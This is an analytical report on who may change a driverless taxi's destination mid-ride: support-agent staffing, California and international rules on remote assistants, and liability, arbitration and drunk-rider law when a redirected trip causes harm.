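If 1% of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides led to a four-minute call, agents would spend 16,000 minutes a week on 4,000 calls. A week has 10,080 minutes, so an average of about 1.6 agents would be on a call at any time. If 5% of rides led to eight-minute calls, the average would be about 16.

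Two agents would not be enough for an average of 1.6 calls at a time, because calls arrive in clusters. Call centers predict waiting times with the Erlang C formula, which is based on the assumption that calls come at random and vary in length. By that formula, with two agents, about 70% of callers would have to wait, and the average wait over all callers would be nearly seven minutes. With four agents, about 95% would get an answer within a minute. Demand also varies with the time of day, so an operator would need more agents on a Saturday night than at dawn.

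Reading addresses back takes little time. If it added ten seconds to each of the 4,000 calls, the extra work would come to about 11 hours a week across the whole service.

A sudden surge is much harder to staff for. If 500 riders call at once, about one for every six cars in Waymo's fleet, and the calls average four minutes, they total 2,000 minutes. Clearing them in ten minutes would take 200 agents, about 125 times the ordinary average, if the work divided evenly. If every call lasted exactly four minutes, 200 agents would finish the last 100 calls after 12 minutes, and meeting the ten-minute target would take 250 agents. A team of ten would need three hours and 20 minutes.

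The 500 calls are an assumption, but disruptions do sometimes affect many cars at once. Business Insider reports that Waymo suspended service in six cities in May 2026 after some of its cars drove into floodwater.

No operator is likely to keep 200 agents on standby for such a day. Zoox says that when its remote assistants are too busy, it can bring in more of them, move work to another center or reduce the number of cars available. Reducing the number of cars limits how many riders can get into difficulty, but it doesn't help those already on board.

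Borrowing staff from remote assistance may not work either, because the event that makes riders call probably also leaves the cars needing their help. A message played in every affected car would help more. If it answered 400 of the 500 callers' questions, 40 agents could handle the other 100 calls in about ten minutes. They should start with the calls that riders marked as urgent, since someone who needs to get away from a flooded street cannot wait while agents answer questions about refunds.

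## Rules for the people who can change a trip

Rules approved in 2026 by California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) require an operator to explain how it works out the number of remote assistants it needs at a given time, but the state does not specify how many agents to keep on duty. It is less clear whether the rider support agents who take riders' calls count as remote assistants. Most of California's requirements for someone who can change a destination depend on whether they do.

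The DMV approved the rules on 28 April, according to Fredly's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), and is phasing some of them in. The rules place the duties on the "manufacturer", which includes a company that installs its driving technology in another company's car. For a driverless taxi, the manufacturer is usually the operator.

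### Four definitions in California

The definitions are in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for test vehicles, and they apply to commercial services too.

A passenger is an occupant who has no role in operating the vehicle while the automated driving system (ADS) is driving. The DMV adds that a passenger may "summon a vehicle or input a destination", so a rider who types in an address is not operating the car. This permission does not cover a support agent in an office or an account holder at home, because neither is an occupant. Still, it would be odd if typing the same address counted as operating the car only because someone else did it. Like SAE International, the DMV excludes choosing destinations and waypoints from the dynamic driving task.

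The DMV's definition of a remote driver follows SAE International's, so entering an address does not make anyone a remote driver.

The definition of a remote assistant has three parts, joined by "and":

- She is not in the driver's seat.
- She can give the vehicle information or advice that helps it continue when it meets a situation it cannot manage, or she alerts the ADS that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition. Remote driving does not count.
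- She can give the vehicle "revised goals and/or tasks".

Remote operations support includes "remote assistance, remote driving, customer support, or dispatching" when a person provides them from a distance to support a vehicle on the road. The term covers rider support agents whether or not they can change a destination.

### What the DMV requires of each role

The detailed duties apply to remote assistants (section 227.40) and remote drivers (section 227.38). Section 228.06 of the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for deployed vehicles extends both sets of duties to commercial services.

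| Requirement | Remote assistant | Remote driver | Support agent who is neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal DMV permit | No | Yes | No |
| Driver's license | Valid license | Valid license, held for the past three years | None under these sections |
| Driving record | No standard | At most one violation point; no at-fault crash with injury or death; no drunk or drugged driving conviction in ten years | No standard |
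| Training | The ADS, escalation and the tools, then each type of request | The ADS, escalation and the tools, then each type of driving task | None under these sections |
| Power to stop the car in its path | Required | Required | Not required |

An operator may assign a request only to an assistant certified for that type of request, and must keep a list of each assistant's certifications. If destination changes were one of those types, the operator would have to train and test every agent who makes them. The DMV does not prescribe the course in detail, so an operator could comply without teaching agents to read an address back or to check whether the caller is in the car.

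A remote assistant must also be the operator's employee, contractor or designee. If a ride-hailing partner's staff took the calls and counted as remote assistants, the operator would need a formal arrangement with them.

The DMV requires the operator to record which jurisdiction issued the license, but does not say that an American state must have issued it. A Philippine license would probably be enough for Waymo's staff in the Philippines. *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, in California Insider, reports that Waymo's chief safety officer mentioned those staff in Senate testimony in February 2026. A license is better evidence that someone can judge a path around a van than that they can choose the right destination, such as the correct branch of a pharmacy.

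The California DMV originally proposed a personal permit for remote assistants as well as remote drivers. San Francisco's transportation agency supported this in comments it prepared with the city's police and fire departments (SFMTA, 2025). According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department dropped the permit for assistants after commenters argued that assistants do not perform the dynamic driving task. The department agreed that permits would be a burden because these workers may often join or leave a company.

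The first reason applies at least as well to an agent who only enters addresses. The second is less convincing for destination changes, because although high turnover makes permits expensive to administer, it also means that more people will have held a job that lets them redirect strangers' trips.

Operators must also describe their remote operations in the safety case they submit for a new commercial permit or a major expansion. The description must cover what triggers a request for assistance, how quickly assistants respond, what data they receive, and the average and maximum delay in the connection. The DMV could therefore see the worst-case delay that Waymo left out of its letter to Senator Markey. Operators may claim confidentiality for business information, so the public might not see it.

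### Whether a support agent is a remote assistant

Do support agents need the license, training and certification in section 227.40 if their operator gives them a tool for entering addresses but no way to advise the car about the road?

Support agents who can change a car's destination arguably meet the DMV's definition. A destination is a goal in ordinary English, and sending the car to the pharmacy instead of home revises it. SAE International says remote assistance *may* include giving revised goals, whereas the DMV made the ability to give them part of its definition. Because that definition also depends on what a person is able to do, an agent with the address tool would have the same status during a call about a lost umbrella.

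The word "and" means that the agent must also be able to advise a car that cannot manage a situation, or alert the ADS that it needs to fall back. An agent who can only enter addresses doesn't meet this requirement.

Waymo's support agents have a button that ends the trip, which might fill the gap. But the DMV defines a fallback as a response to a system failure or to the car leaving the conditions it was designed for. Stopping because a rider has changed her mind doesn't fit that definition, though stopping a car that keeps circling a parking lot comes much closer.

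The opposing reading is that the agent is doing customer support or dispatching, which the DMV lists separately from remote assistance. If entering an address were remote assistance, the separate entry for "dispatching" would seem redundant. SAE International's notes also classify destination instructions as dispatch.

The California DMV did not copy that note into its rules, but its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) described the aim of matching SAE's terms. The department later amended its definition of a remote assistant after companies complained that its proposal did not fit industry standards, and it explained that the amendment aligns the definition with J3016. This explanation supports the narrower reading but does not settle the matter, because it does not mention destinations.

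The narrower reading seems better for an agent who can only change destinations, because the three-part definition is hard to dismiss and the department has said which standard it was following.

A support worker who can also advise the car would be a remote assistant on either reading of the rules. This applies to Tesla's remote workers, who answer riders, suggest paths and can change destinations. They can also drive the car at up to 10 mph, so they would need remote driver permits if Tesla used them for a driverless service in California. Waymo's Event Response agents who are certified in remote assistance would also be remote assistants, whether or not they can enter an address.

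The broader reading would also be awkward because every remote assistant must be able to immobilize the car and bring it to a controlled stop "in its current travel path". If support agents became remote assistants because they could enter an address, the operator would have to give all of them a tool for stopping a car in a traffic lane, which is a more dangerous power than changing the destination. An operator might instead limit address changes to a small certified team, but then a rider who wanted a new destination would have to wait for a transfer.

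Under the narrower reading, section 227.40 requires a license, training and certification for a worker who suggests a 20-meter detour around a van, but not for one who sends the car across town. This difference makes sense if the only concern is preventing crashes, but much less if the rules should also protect riders from being taken to the wrong address.

Section 228.06 is one more argument for including support agents, because it applies to any manufacturer that provides remote operations support, a term that includes customer support. However, its heading mentions only remote drivers and remote assistants, and the two sections it cites set requirements for individuals only in those roles. A manufacturer with a help line therefore falls under section 228.06, but answering the phone probably doesn't make every support agent a remote assistant.

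An investigator can find out which interpretation an operator has adopted by requesting its certification records. If the records list "destination change" as a type of request, the operator already treats the command as remote assistance. If they don't, the investigator can then ask which team can send the command and what training that team receives.

### When police or firefighters change the trip

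California's rules are clearer about emergency officials than about riders. During a traffic stop or vehicle inspection, a remote assistant must follow the officer's commands and may not make the car move unless the officer directs it. If a rider asked to go to a pharmacy during a stop, an assistant who entered the address and caused the car to leave without the officer's direction would break this rule. The rule would not cover a support agent who was not a remote assistant, but the operator would still have to explain why the car left the stop.

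Remote assistants must also be able to move the car as an emergency official directs. The DMV was presumably thinking of a car blocking a fire engine, but it set no limit on distance, so the rule could cover an officer telling an assistant to send the car to a police station with the rider inside. Requiring the operator to have this ability does not give the officer legal authority to detain the rider.

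Officials can also redirect many cars at once with an emergency geofencing message, which identifies an area that driverless cars must leave or avoid. For test vehicles, the California DMV gives the operator two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet. At 30 mph a car covers a mile in that time, so some cars may enter the area before the instruction reaches them. Sierra Daily News reports that operators who violate the department's rules may have their permits restricted or suspended.

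If the pharmacy is inside the area, neither the rider nor an agent can send the car there. The two-minute requirement does not cover what happens to the rider. A car could meet it by turning around and stopping a mile from where she needs to be. Waymo's own map closure similarly left a couple short of their San Francisco hotel. The operator would do better to ask her where she wants to get out, or at least tell her before the car turns around.

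Emergency officials are also entitled to a faster answer than riders. From 1 July 2026, a company applying to test driverless passenger cars must certify that its dedicated emergency line will connect officials within 30 seconds to someone who knows the car's situation. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* also reports the 30-second requirement. For riders, the driverless testing section requires two-way communication in case of a failure or danger but sets no answering time. Waymo's 60-second figure describes its typical performance.

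#### Notices of noncompliance

Since 1 July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance when a car in autonomous mode appears to break a traffic law. These notices, which news reports call citations, work differently from ordinary tickets. The officer addresses the notice to the manufacturer, which must send its contents to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review.

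After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to a company representative who comes to the scene. If there was no stop, the officer can mail it within 72 hours. The company need not report a notice it never receives. If the officer mails the notice on the third day, delivery takes three more days, and the company takes its full 72 hours to report it, the DMV will learn of the incident nine days after it happened. The operator should keep its record of any destination change for at least that long.

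A destination change does not break a traffic law by itself. If an agent sends the car to the pharmacy and the ADS stops in a bus lane outside, the notice concerns the stop. The officer records the road and the GPS coordinates but cannot see that an agent entered a new address two minutes earlier. The DMV would have to get that from the operator, which it can do through a formal request for information about an incident.

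The notice may not apply to a violation that occurs while a remote driver is steering, because the DMV defines autonomous mode as the ADS performing the dynamic driving task.

The department can restrict, suspend or revoke a permit. For test vehicles, the grounds include an act by an employee or contractor that makes the company's operations pose an unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. A support agent's repeatedly sending cars onto flooded streets might qualify, but safely delivering a rider to the wrong pharmacy almost certainly would not.

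### The utilities commission's passenger safety plans

That rider's complaint is closer to the work of the California Public Utilities Commission, which decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. Its November 2020 decision, which created the driverless passenger programs, requires each company to file a passenger safety plan. In it, the company must explain how it will respond to unsafe situations inside and around the car, let passengers contact it during a ride, answer them promptly and fully, and handle their complaints. It must also show how these measures will serve passengers with disabilities.

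These requirements fit a destination change better than the DMV's because they are about the passenger and apply whether or not anyone was driving. If a frightened rider asks an agent to send the car to a police station, the agent's answer is part of the company's response to an unsafe situation. The commission can judge whether that response was timely and complete without deciding whether the agent was a remote assistant.

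The weakness is that each company writes its own plan. The commission neither required operators to give agents an address tool nor set a procedure for using one. It accepted Waymo's plans without requiring the company to say whether its agents can enter an address.

An operator must file an updated plan when a change to its service materially affects the plan. Letting agents correct a misspelled street might not count, but letting them move a threatened rider to a safer place probably would, since it would change how the company responds to danger. The commission could remove the doubt by asking every operator to state who can change a destination during a ride, whose agreement those people need and what record they keep.

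### The European Union, France, Germany and the United Kingdom

European Union Regulation 2022/1426, on approving fully automated vehicles, allows for a "remote intervention operator", meaning an individual worker rather than a company. This person may remotely perform the tasks of an on-board attendant when it is safe to do so, including choosing or changing the route or stops for passengers. The automated driving system must keep driving throughout.

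An agent who enters the pharmacy's address therefore fits the EU's definition, and there is no need to debate what a "goal" is. But the regulation governs vehicle approval. It allows a vehicle's design to include this kind of help, and leaves most questions about a worker's license and training to national law.

France has gone further by defining remote intervention in its transport code to include instructing the navigation system to choose or change a route or the stopping points for passengers. Anyone who intervenes must have authorization for that work, training, and a driver's license. As the code is worded, a support agent who adds the pharmacy as a stop needs the authorization even if she cannot influence any maneuver. The French system is for services on predefined routes or within predefined zones, which would also limit the addresses she could enter.

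This is hard to reconcile with the French transport ministry's view that skipping a stop for a reason unrelated to safety is not an intervention in the vehicle's operation. Since the ministry's paper is not binding, a cautious operator would follow the code and authorize anyone who can change a stop.

By contrast, Germany's Road Traffic Act has since 2021 required a person to provide "technical supervision" of autonomous vehicles. This supervisor can approve maneuvers the vehicle proposes, and must assess each proposal, deactivate the driving function when necessary, and contact the people on board when the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition. A 2022 ordinance requires supervisors to have, broadly, an engineering or technician's background and a driver's license.

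German law does not list choosing a destination among the supervisor's tasks. An operator could presumably let an ordinary support agent enter a new address, such as a pharmacy's, provided that a qualified engineer remained responsible for the vehicle as its supervisor. This would be a sensible use of the engineer's time, but it would leave the operator to judge whether the agent is competent.

Germany has better rules for preserving evidence. The vehicle's keeper must store certain data, including commands sent to the vehicle from outside, after events such as a collision or an intervention by the supervisor. The record should therefore include the new address if the car crashed on the way to the pharmacy, but the keeper might not have to store it if the car arrived safely at the wrong branch.

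Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a licensed operating company will be responsible for detecting and responding to problems on journeys with no "user in charge", meaning no one in the vehicle who must be ready to drive. The Act defines control as control of the vehicle's motion, so a support agent can change the destination without taking control, as long as nobody is watching the vehicle in order to intervene immediately in the driving.

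Ministers still have to write much of the licensing scheme in regulations, which might set qualifications for support staff. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. The licensed operator will be responsible for the journey whichever team takes the call, so it matters less whether the agent is a remote assistant or a dispatcher.

### Japan and China

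Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless services since April 2023. An operator needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission and must submit a plan that covers where and how its vehicles will run. It must also appoint a supervisor, who may work remotely. The plan restricts destination changes more than the supervisor requirement does, because an agent cannot lawfully send the car outside the approved area. Within that area, the rules deal more with monitoring the vehicle and responding to accidents than with who chooses the destination.

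In China, the transport ministry's trial guidelines of December 2023 allow fully automated taxis to rely on remote safety staff in designated areas if the city government agrees. The guidelines require at least one remote staff member for every three vehicles. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty and would need about 1,000 at that ratio.

The national guidelines set the staffing ratio for safety, not rider support. More staff could mean quicker help, but a company could meet the ratio and still leave riders on hold. City rules also differ, so the national guidelines do not show what changes an agent in Wuhan or Beijing may make to a trip.

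### Federal proposals in the United States

Senator Markey's office found that no federal standard governs remote assistance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulates vehicle equipment and requires companies to report certain crashes, but it does not license remote staff. It would learn of a wrong destination only if the trip ended in a reportable crash or led to a complaint, and the crash report might not mention the address.

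California's rules already cover part of what Markey has promised to put in a bill. They require licenses and training, and they require operators to report their connection delays to the DMV. They do not require remote staff to work in the United States, and adding that requirement is the biggest change a federal law like the one Markey has promised would make for Waymo.

Congress is also considering the SELF DRIVE Act, which a House subcommittee advanced in February 2026. The bill would require developers to prepare a safety case and would let companies put many more vehicles without conventional controls on the road. Under a federal safety case, operators could have to explain their remote staffing to federal regulators, as they do to state regulators under California's. Federal regulators might also learn about redirected trips, depending on how broadly they defined the staff the safety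 case had to cover.

Markey's bill will have the same drafting problem if it borrows SAE International's definition of remote assistance, which excludes a support agent who only enters addresses, regardless of where she works or how slow her connection is. The French wording, which names routes and stopping points, would include her. Congress could also avoid job titles and require a record of every command from outside the vehicle that changes its destination, including the sender's name and whether the rider agreed.

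## Who is responsible when a changed destination leads to harm

Until a law requires operators to keep a single record of every outside command that changes a destination, investigators have to assemble one from several systems. Responsibility can depend on a small detail, such as whether the rider said "yes" before or after the agent sent the new address.

### The records of a redirected trip

An investigator should ask for six records:

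| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The whole call or chat | Who asked for the change, and in what words |
| The agent's identity and permissions | Who sent the command, who employs them, and whether they had training for it |
| The old and new destinations, as map positions | Whether the agent entered what the rider asked for (a street address may not show which side of a building) |
| The confirmation | Who accepted the change, and on which device |
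| The ADS's response | Whether it accepted, adjusted or refused the destination, and where it chose to stop |
| Door, screen and camera data at drop-off | Which door the rider used, and what the car warned her about |

Each record needs a timestamp, and the systems that make the records need synchronized clocks. Suppose a rider agrees to a new address at 6:04:10 and the agent sends it at 6:04:25. If the call system's clock runs 20 seconds fast, the recording shows her agreeing at 6:04:30, and the agent appears to have acted without her consent.

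Operators have said the most about how they log commands to the car. In the file of letters to Senator Markey that includes Interiano's, Waymo says it logs every interaction between an agent and a vehicle, and Zoox says it records everything its remote assistants enter. May Mobility records its agents' screens and writes their proposals to the vehicle's log, but once a session ends, it does not keep the raw data streamed to the agent. Tesla also keeps logs, but says stored vehicle data is inaccessible unless there is a safety-critical event, the user consents or the law requires access. If a Tesla took a rider to the wrong pharmacy but she was unharmed, she might therefore have to consent before anyone could check the stored data.

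None of these statements explains how an operator would match a command to the phone call that prompted it. Waymo documents remote assistance in what it calls proprietary databases but does not say whether these share a trip number with its case records of riders' calls. A ride booked through another company's app adds a third set of records. According to Waymo's privacy policy, that company may pass on the requested drop-off address and the rider's support inquiries.

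California requires driverless services to keep some of this evidence. The state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) orders them to record all communications between passengers in the vehicle and the "remote operator", keep the recordings for a year and hand them over on request. When companies objected on privacy grounds, the CPUC answered in a 2018 revised proposed decision that the recordings could help it investigate an incident.

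It is less clear whether the order covers rider support. CPUC's *Basic Information for AV Testing Pilot Programs* (2018) took its definition of a remote operator from the motor vehicle rules of the time, which described someone who "engages and monitors" the vehicle and can talk to its occupants. A support agent who only answers calls may neither engage nor monitor the vehicle. The order's purpose favors including such agents, since an investigator would want to hear a rider's call. Either way, the wording does not cover a call from a parent at home.

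The one-year period is also shorter than the two years California generally gives an injured person to sue, so an operator could lawfully delete the record of the call a year before the deadline. An injured rider should ask the operator early, in writing, to preserve it.

Other official records help less. The 2018 instructions say that a charter carrier's waybill must name the person who arranged the trip and at least one passenger, and give the origin and destination. The waybill could distinguish the account holder from the rider, but it might show only the original destination. The quarterly trip data in the commission's 2020 order include where each passenger got out but have no field for a changed destination. The commission adopted new reporting requirements in November 2024, which may require more data.

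### A wrong drop-off beside fast traffic

Suppose an operator lets its support agents set destinations. A rider in California asks an agent to send the car to a pharmacy whose entrance is on a quiet side street. The agent puts the map pin on the other side of the building, on a four-lane road where traffic moves at 45 mph. The car drives there lawfully and stops legally at the curb. The rider opens the left rear door and steps out, and a passing car hits her and breaks her leg.

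Her most obvious claim is negligence. She would have to show that someone owed her a duty of care and fell short of it, and that this caused her injury. Misplacing the pin was careless if a reasonable agent would have checked which side the entrance was on. Causation is harder to prove, because a wrong destination usually does no physical harm by itself.

Courts faced this problem when trains carried passengers past their stations. In *Central of Georgia Railway v. Price* (1898), a conductor put a stranded passenger up in a hotel, where a lamp exploded and burned her. Georgia's supreme court held that the railroad was not liable, because its mistake had only put her in the place where an unrelated accident happened. In *Hines v. Garrett* (1921), a conductor told a young woman to walk back to her stop through an area known to be dangerous, and a man attacked her on the way. Virginia's highest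 court held that the railroad could be liable, because it should have foreseen that kind of harm.

The pharmacy case is closer to *Hines*. The side of a building where a passenger gets out matters partly because one side may have fast traffic. If she had instead slipped on a wet floor inside the wrong pharmacy, her claim against the operator would be much more like *Price*.

#### Dividing the blame

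The rider did nothing careless by asking for a pharmacy. She may share the blame for how she got out, because California's Vehicle Code forbids opening a door on the traffic side unless it is reasonably safe. Under *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), her share of the blame reduces her compensation but doesn't end her claim. That share should be smaller if an agent had told her it was safe to get out. Waymo tells riders in its rules to follow support agents' instructions in an emergency, so an operator would have little basis for blaming a frightened rider who did.

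The support agent may be personally negligent but probably has little money, so the rider has little reason to sue the agent alone. An employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, so if the operator employs the agent, the operator is liable for that negligence too.

The company's liability is less automatic if the agent works for a contractor, because companies are often not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness. Tesla told Markey that all its remote assistance operators are its own employees. Waymo said that vendor partners oversee its remote assistants in the Philippines, under Waymo's direct supervision, but did not say who employs its rider support agents. One of the exceptions to the contractor rule fits well here. In *Eli v. Murphy* (1952), California's supreme court held that a trucking company operating under a public permit could not avoid liability by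 hiring a contractor to do the hauling. A driverless taxi company also carries people under a permit. No appellate court appears to have applied that exception to a call center, but it would be odd if an operator could avoid its duty to a passenger by outsourcing the support call in which her destination is changed.

An agent's location should matter little. In its 2018 proposed decision, the CPUC reasoned that a vehicle that does harm in California is subject to California law even if someone controls it from another state. Collecting money from a foreign vendor would be harder, so the rider has another reason to sue the operator.

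The operator may also be directly at fault. If its software showed the agent a street address but not the entrance, or if it never trained the agent to read the location back, the rider can blame the operator's decisions. That claim does not require proof that this agent was careless, and it may be the stronger one if dozens of agents have made the same mistake.

The ADS developer may also be responsible because its software, not the agent, chose the exact place to stop after accepting a pin on a fast road. Reasonably designed software might have looked for a side street or warned the rider to use the right-hand door. At Waymo, Zoox and Tesla, the developer and the operator are the same company. When they are separate, each may blame the other, and their contract may determine who finally pays.

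If the driver of the passing car was speeding or looking at his phone, a jury could put much of the blame on him.

Suppose the rider has $300,000 in medical bills and lost wages and $200,000 in pain and suffering. The jury assigns 10% of the fault to her, 30% to the passing driver and 60% to the operator. If both defendants can pay, the operator pays $300,000. If the passing driver has no money or insurance, California law makes the operator cover his part of the bills and wages too, but not his part of the pain and suffering. The operator then owes $390,000, and the rider does not recover the driver's $60,000 share of the pain and suffering.

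#### The higher duty of passenger carriers

In California, a carrier that transports people for pay must use "the utmost care and diligence" for their safety (Civil Code section 2100). This standard would help the rider, because even a small lapse, such as not asking which entrance she wanted, could violate it.

The operator's permit doesn't settle whether it owes riders the higher duty that traditionally belongs to common carriers, which serve the general public. Driverless taxi companies hold charter-party permits, according to Baker (2026), *Track 1A Decision*, a proposal that the utilities commission can vote on from 8 October 2026. The statute behind those permits covers "common or contract carriage". A service that anyone can summon with an app looks like a common carrier, and California's supreme court has read the category broadly, holding in *Gomez v. Superior Court* (2005) that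 it can include the operator of a Disneyland ride. No appellate court appears to have decided the question for a driverless taxi.

The timing of the injury also helps her claim. In *McGettigan v. Bay Area Rapid Transit District* (1997), a California court held that the heightened duty ended once a train passenger was safely on the platform. A rider with one foot in a traffic lane has not yet reached a similarly safe place.

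New York's highest court abandoned the higher standard of care for carriers in *Bethel v. New York City Transit Authority* (1998), and Arizona's did the same in *Nunez v. Professional Transit Management* (2012). A jury in Phoenix would therefore decide only whether the operator took reasonable care.

#### Product liability

A rider who sues over a defective product doesn't have to prove carelessness. In California she can show that the design was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or that its risks outweighed its benefits. A car that chose a space beside 45 mph traffic without warning her might meet one of these tests. The agent's mistake would not be a product defect, but the tool the agent used might be defective if it made the mistake easy to make.

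The law is unsettled on whether a rider can bring a strict product liability claim against a company that builds its own cars' driving system and sells only rides. Strict product liability covers those who put a product on the market. In *Ferrari v. Grand Canyon Dories* (1995), a California court held that a rafting company sold a service and was not strictly liable for its raft. A driverless taxi company could make the same argument, although, unlike the rafting company, it designed the product it uses. If a separate developer supplied the driving system, the rider has a more conventional claim against that developer.

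Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), would avoid much of this by making manufacturers pay for injuries that arise from highly automated driving, without proof of fault or defect. Their proposal would suit crashes better than injuries that follow from a wrong destination, since a manufacturer could argue that such an injury arose from the support call rather than from the driving.

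### The same trip with one fact changed

| Change | Main effect on responsibility |
|---|---|
| The car breaks a traffic law on the way | Adds to the case against the operator and developer, but only if the violation contributed to the injury |
| The agent acts without the rider's consent | Adds a possible claim for false imprisonment against the agent and operator |
| The rider gave the wrong address | Removes most of the case against the agent; leaves the duty to stop somewhere safe |

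Suppose the car runs a red light a mile before the pharmacy but arrives without incident. The violation matters to the police and the regulator but adds almost nothing to the rider's claim, because California law presumes negligence only if the violation caused the injury and the rule broken was meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the car had instead stopped in a place where stopping is illegal because traffic passes too close, she could rely on that violation directly, and the blame would shift from the agent toward the ADS.

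A court may also have to decide what it means for a car to be negligent. In *Nilsson v. General Motors*, filed in 2018, a motorcyclist claimed that a self-driving test car had itself driven carelessly. The parties settled before the court ruled.

An agent who changes the destination without asking the rider could be liable for false imprisonment. In California, that means intentionally confining someone without consent or lawful authority, even briefly, and a moving car confines the people in it. An agent who sends an unwilling rider across town to punish her could be liable even if she gets out unhurt. False imprisonment is also a crime. An agent who misheard the rider has not confined her intentionally, and one who redirects an unconscious rider to a hospital could argue that the emergency justified it.

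If a support agent changes a rider's destination without asking and harm results, the operator's liability depends on why the agent did it. An employer is usually liable for misconduct that grows out of the job, such as a misguided attempt to help, and less often for misconduct driven by a purely personal grudge. The operator cannot present the agent as a rogue employee if its own policy was to redirect riders without asking.

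If the rider herself named the wrong side of the building, the agent wasn't careless in following her request unless something should have made him doubt the address. But her mistake was about where the pharmacy's entrance was, and it didn't justify letting her out beside fast traffic. The ADS still chose the space, and the operator still owed her a safe place to get out, so the claim over the stop is largely unaffected.

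The same reasoning limits the agent's responsibility in the original case. An error in the address contributes less to an injury at the curb when the ADS has more freedom to choose where to stop.

### When a British insurer pays first

In Great Britain, the injured person may not have to start by finding out who was at fault. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of an automated vehicle is liable for an accident the vehicle causes while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as a software developer. *Governing autonomous vehicles* (2018) explains that the Act was meant to keep these accidents within ordinary motor insurance so that victims would be compensated faster.

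The Act may not cover the pharmacy case. The car had stopped when the passing driver hit the rider, so the insurer could argue that the car was no longer driving itself or did not cause the accident. The rider could reply that the ADS chose the stopping place and that the Act covers accidents a vehicle only partly causes. No reported judgment appears to have settled this. If the insurer won, the rider could still bring an ordinary negligence claim. Her own carelessness in opening the door could reduce her compensation under either claim.

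California has no equivalent rule. It requires companies to show that they can pay up to $5 million in claims, so money is likely to be available, but the rider must still prove her case.

### What the terms of service change

A rider's claim may go to arbitration instead of a jury. Waymo's terms of service (Waymo, October 2023) require riders to arbitrate certain disputes and waive class actions. People accept these terms by using the service, "including as a guest in a ride requested by another user". Uber's *U.S. Terms of Use* also require individual arbitration of claims against Uber, which matters where people book driverless cars through its app.

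Arbitration moves the dispute to a private decision-maker but leaves the underlying law much the same. The operator still owes its duty of care, and a rider who proves her case can still win compensation. But she loses the public hearing and usually most of the right to appeal, and other riders lose a precedent they could have cited. This may help to explain why courts have answered so few of the questions in this area.

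Account holders who tapped "agree" to the terms of service will probably have to arbitrate their claims. In *McGinty v. Zheng* (2024), a New Jersey appeals court sent a couple to arbitration over a crash in an Uber, although they said their daughter had accepted the latest terms while ordering food.

A guest has a better argument against the clause. The federal appeals court for California held in *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022) that online terms bind people only if they had reasonably conspicuous notice and clearly showed their agreement. Someone who rode in a friend's taxi and never saw the app had no such notice and showed no agreement. Minors can generally cancel their contracts in California, so a teenager may avoid the clause too. The driver of another car never agreed to the terms and can go to court.

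In California, a common carrier's terms of service cannot exclude liability for gross negligence, fraud or willful wrongdoing, so they would not protect an operator whose agent deliberately took a rider somewhere against her will. An arbitration clause between rider and operator also doesn't stop the utilities commission from demanding the recording of the call.

### Whether the rider becomes the driver

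Riders are unsure who is responsible for a driverless car. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), one rider reasoned that the car "follows my instructions" and that an accident would not have happened if the passenger had not chosen the ride. The second point is also true of someone who hails an ordinary taxi, so it proves little. The first is more serious for a rider who has been drinking, because she may have committed a crime if giving the car a new destination counts as driving or controlling it.

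California's drink-driving law applies to a person who "drives". The state's supreme court held in *Mercer v. Department of Motor Vehicles* (1991) that driving requires deliberately moving the vehicle. A passenger can meet this test. In *In re Queen T.* (1993), a girl who steered while someone else worked the pedals counted as driving, but a rider who types an address neither steers nor works the pedals.

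Prosecutors have a better argument under a different California statute, section 38750 of the Vehicle Code. It defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if that seat is empty, whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage". A Waymo rider presses a button to start the ride, but the ADS has already driven the car to the pickup, so the company engaged it before she got in. The California DMV's *Express Terms*, a draft of its 2026 rules, also states that a passenger who enters a destination does not engage the technology. Changing the destination halfway through a ride is even weaker evidence of engaging the ADS, since it is already engaged by then.

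Many other states punish being in "actual physical control" of a vehicle while drunk, which can cover someone who isn't driving, such as a man asleep at the wheel with the keys in his pocket. Florida's standard jury instruction requires a person to be in or on the vehicle and have the capability to operate it. A prosecutor could argue that a rider who can redirect the car and make it pull over has some of that capability. Florida has largely addressed this by deeming an engaged ADS to be the operator, but the statute doesn't expressly rule out a passenger being in physical control.

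In Arizona drunk-driving cases, the jury asks whether the person's current or imminent control of the vehicle presented a real danger (*State v. Zaragoza*, 2009). Changing the destination from home to a pharmacy presents very little danger. A drunk rider could still choose a foolish destination, but the ADS would do the driving, and the rider's intoxication would not impair it.

Texas law leaves the most room to prosecute a drunk rider who requests a new destination. Its courts ask whether a drunk person took action to affect the functioning of a vehicle in a way that would enable its use (*Denton v. State*, 1995). A new destination affects what the car does. The state's 2017 law on automated vehicles treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator, but only for traffic and motor vehicle laws, and the drunk-driving offense is in the Penal Code. The rider's best defense is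 that the car was already in use and her request only changed where it was going.

Scholars have disagreed about whether people in automated cars generally should be liable for harm. *Governing autonomous vehicles* cites work by Collingwood and by Douma and Palodichuk for the view that the people inside no longer control the vehicle, which removes the usual reason for blaming them. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) describes an opposing argument that an occupant who appears attentive should remain solely liable even while the system drives. It also describes a middle position, under which liability depends on the physical capacity and alertness of the person in the driver's seat.

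A 1969 cruise-control case supports the stricter side. In *State v. Packin*, a New Jersey court held that a motorist who hands his car over to an automatic device is still driving it. But that motorist was at the wheel and had to watch the speed. A taxi rider never took charge of the car and has no such task to hand over.

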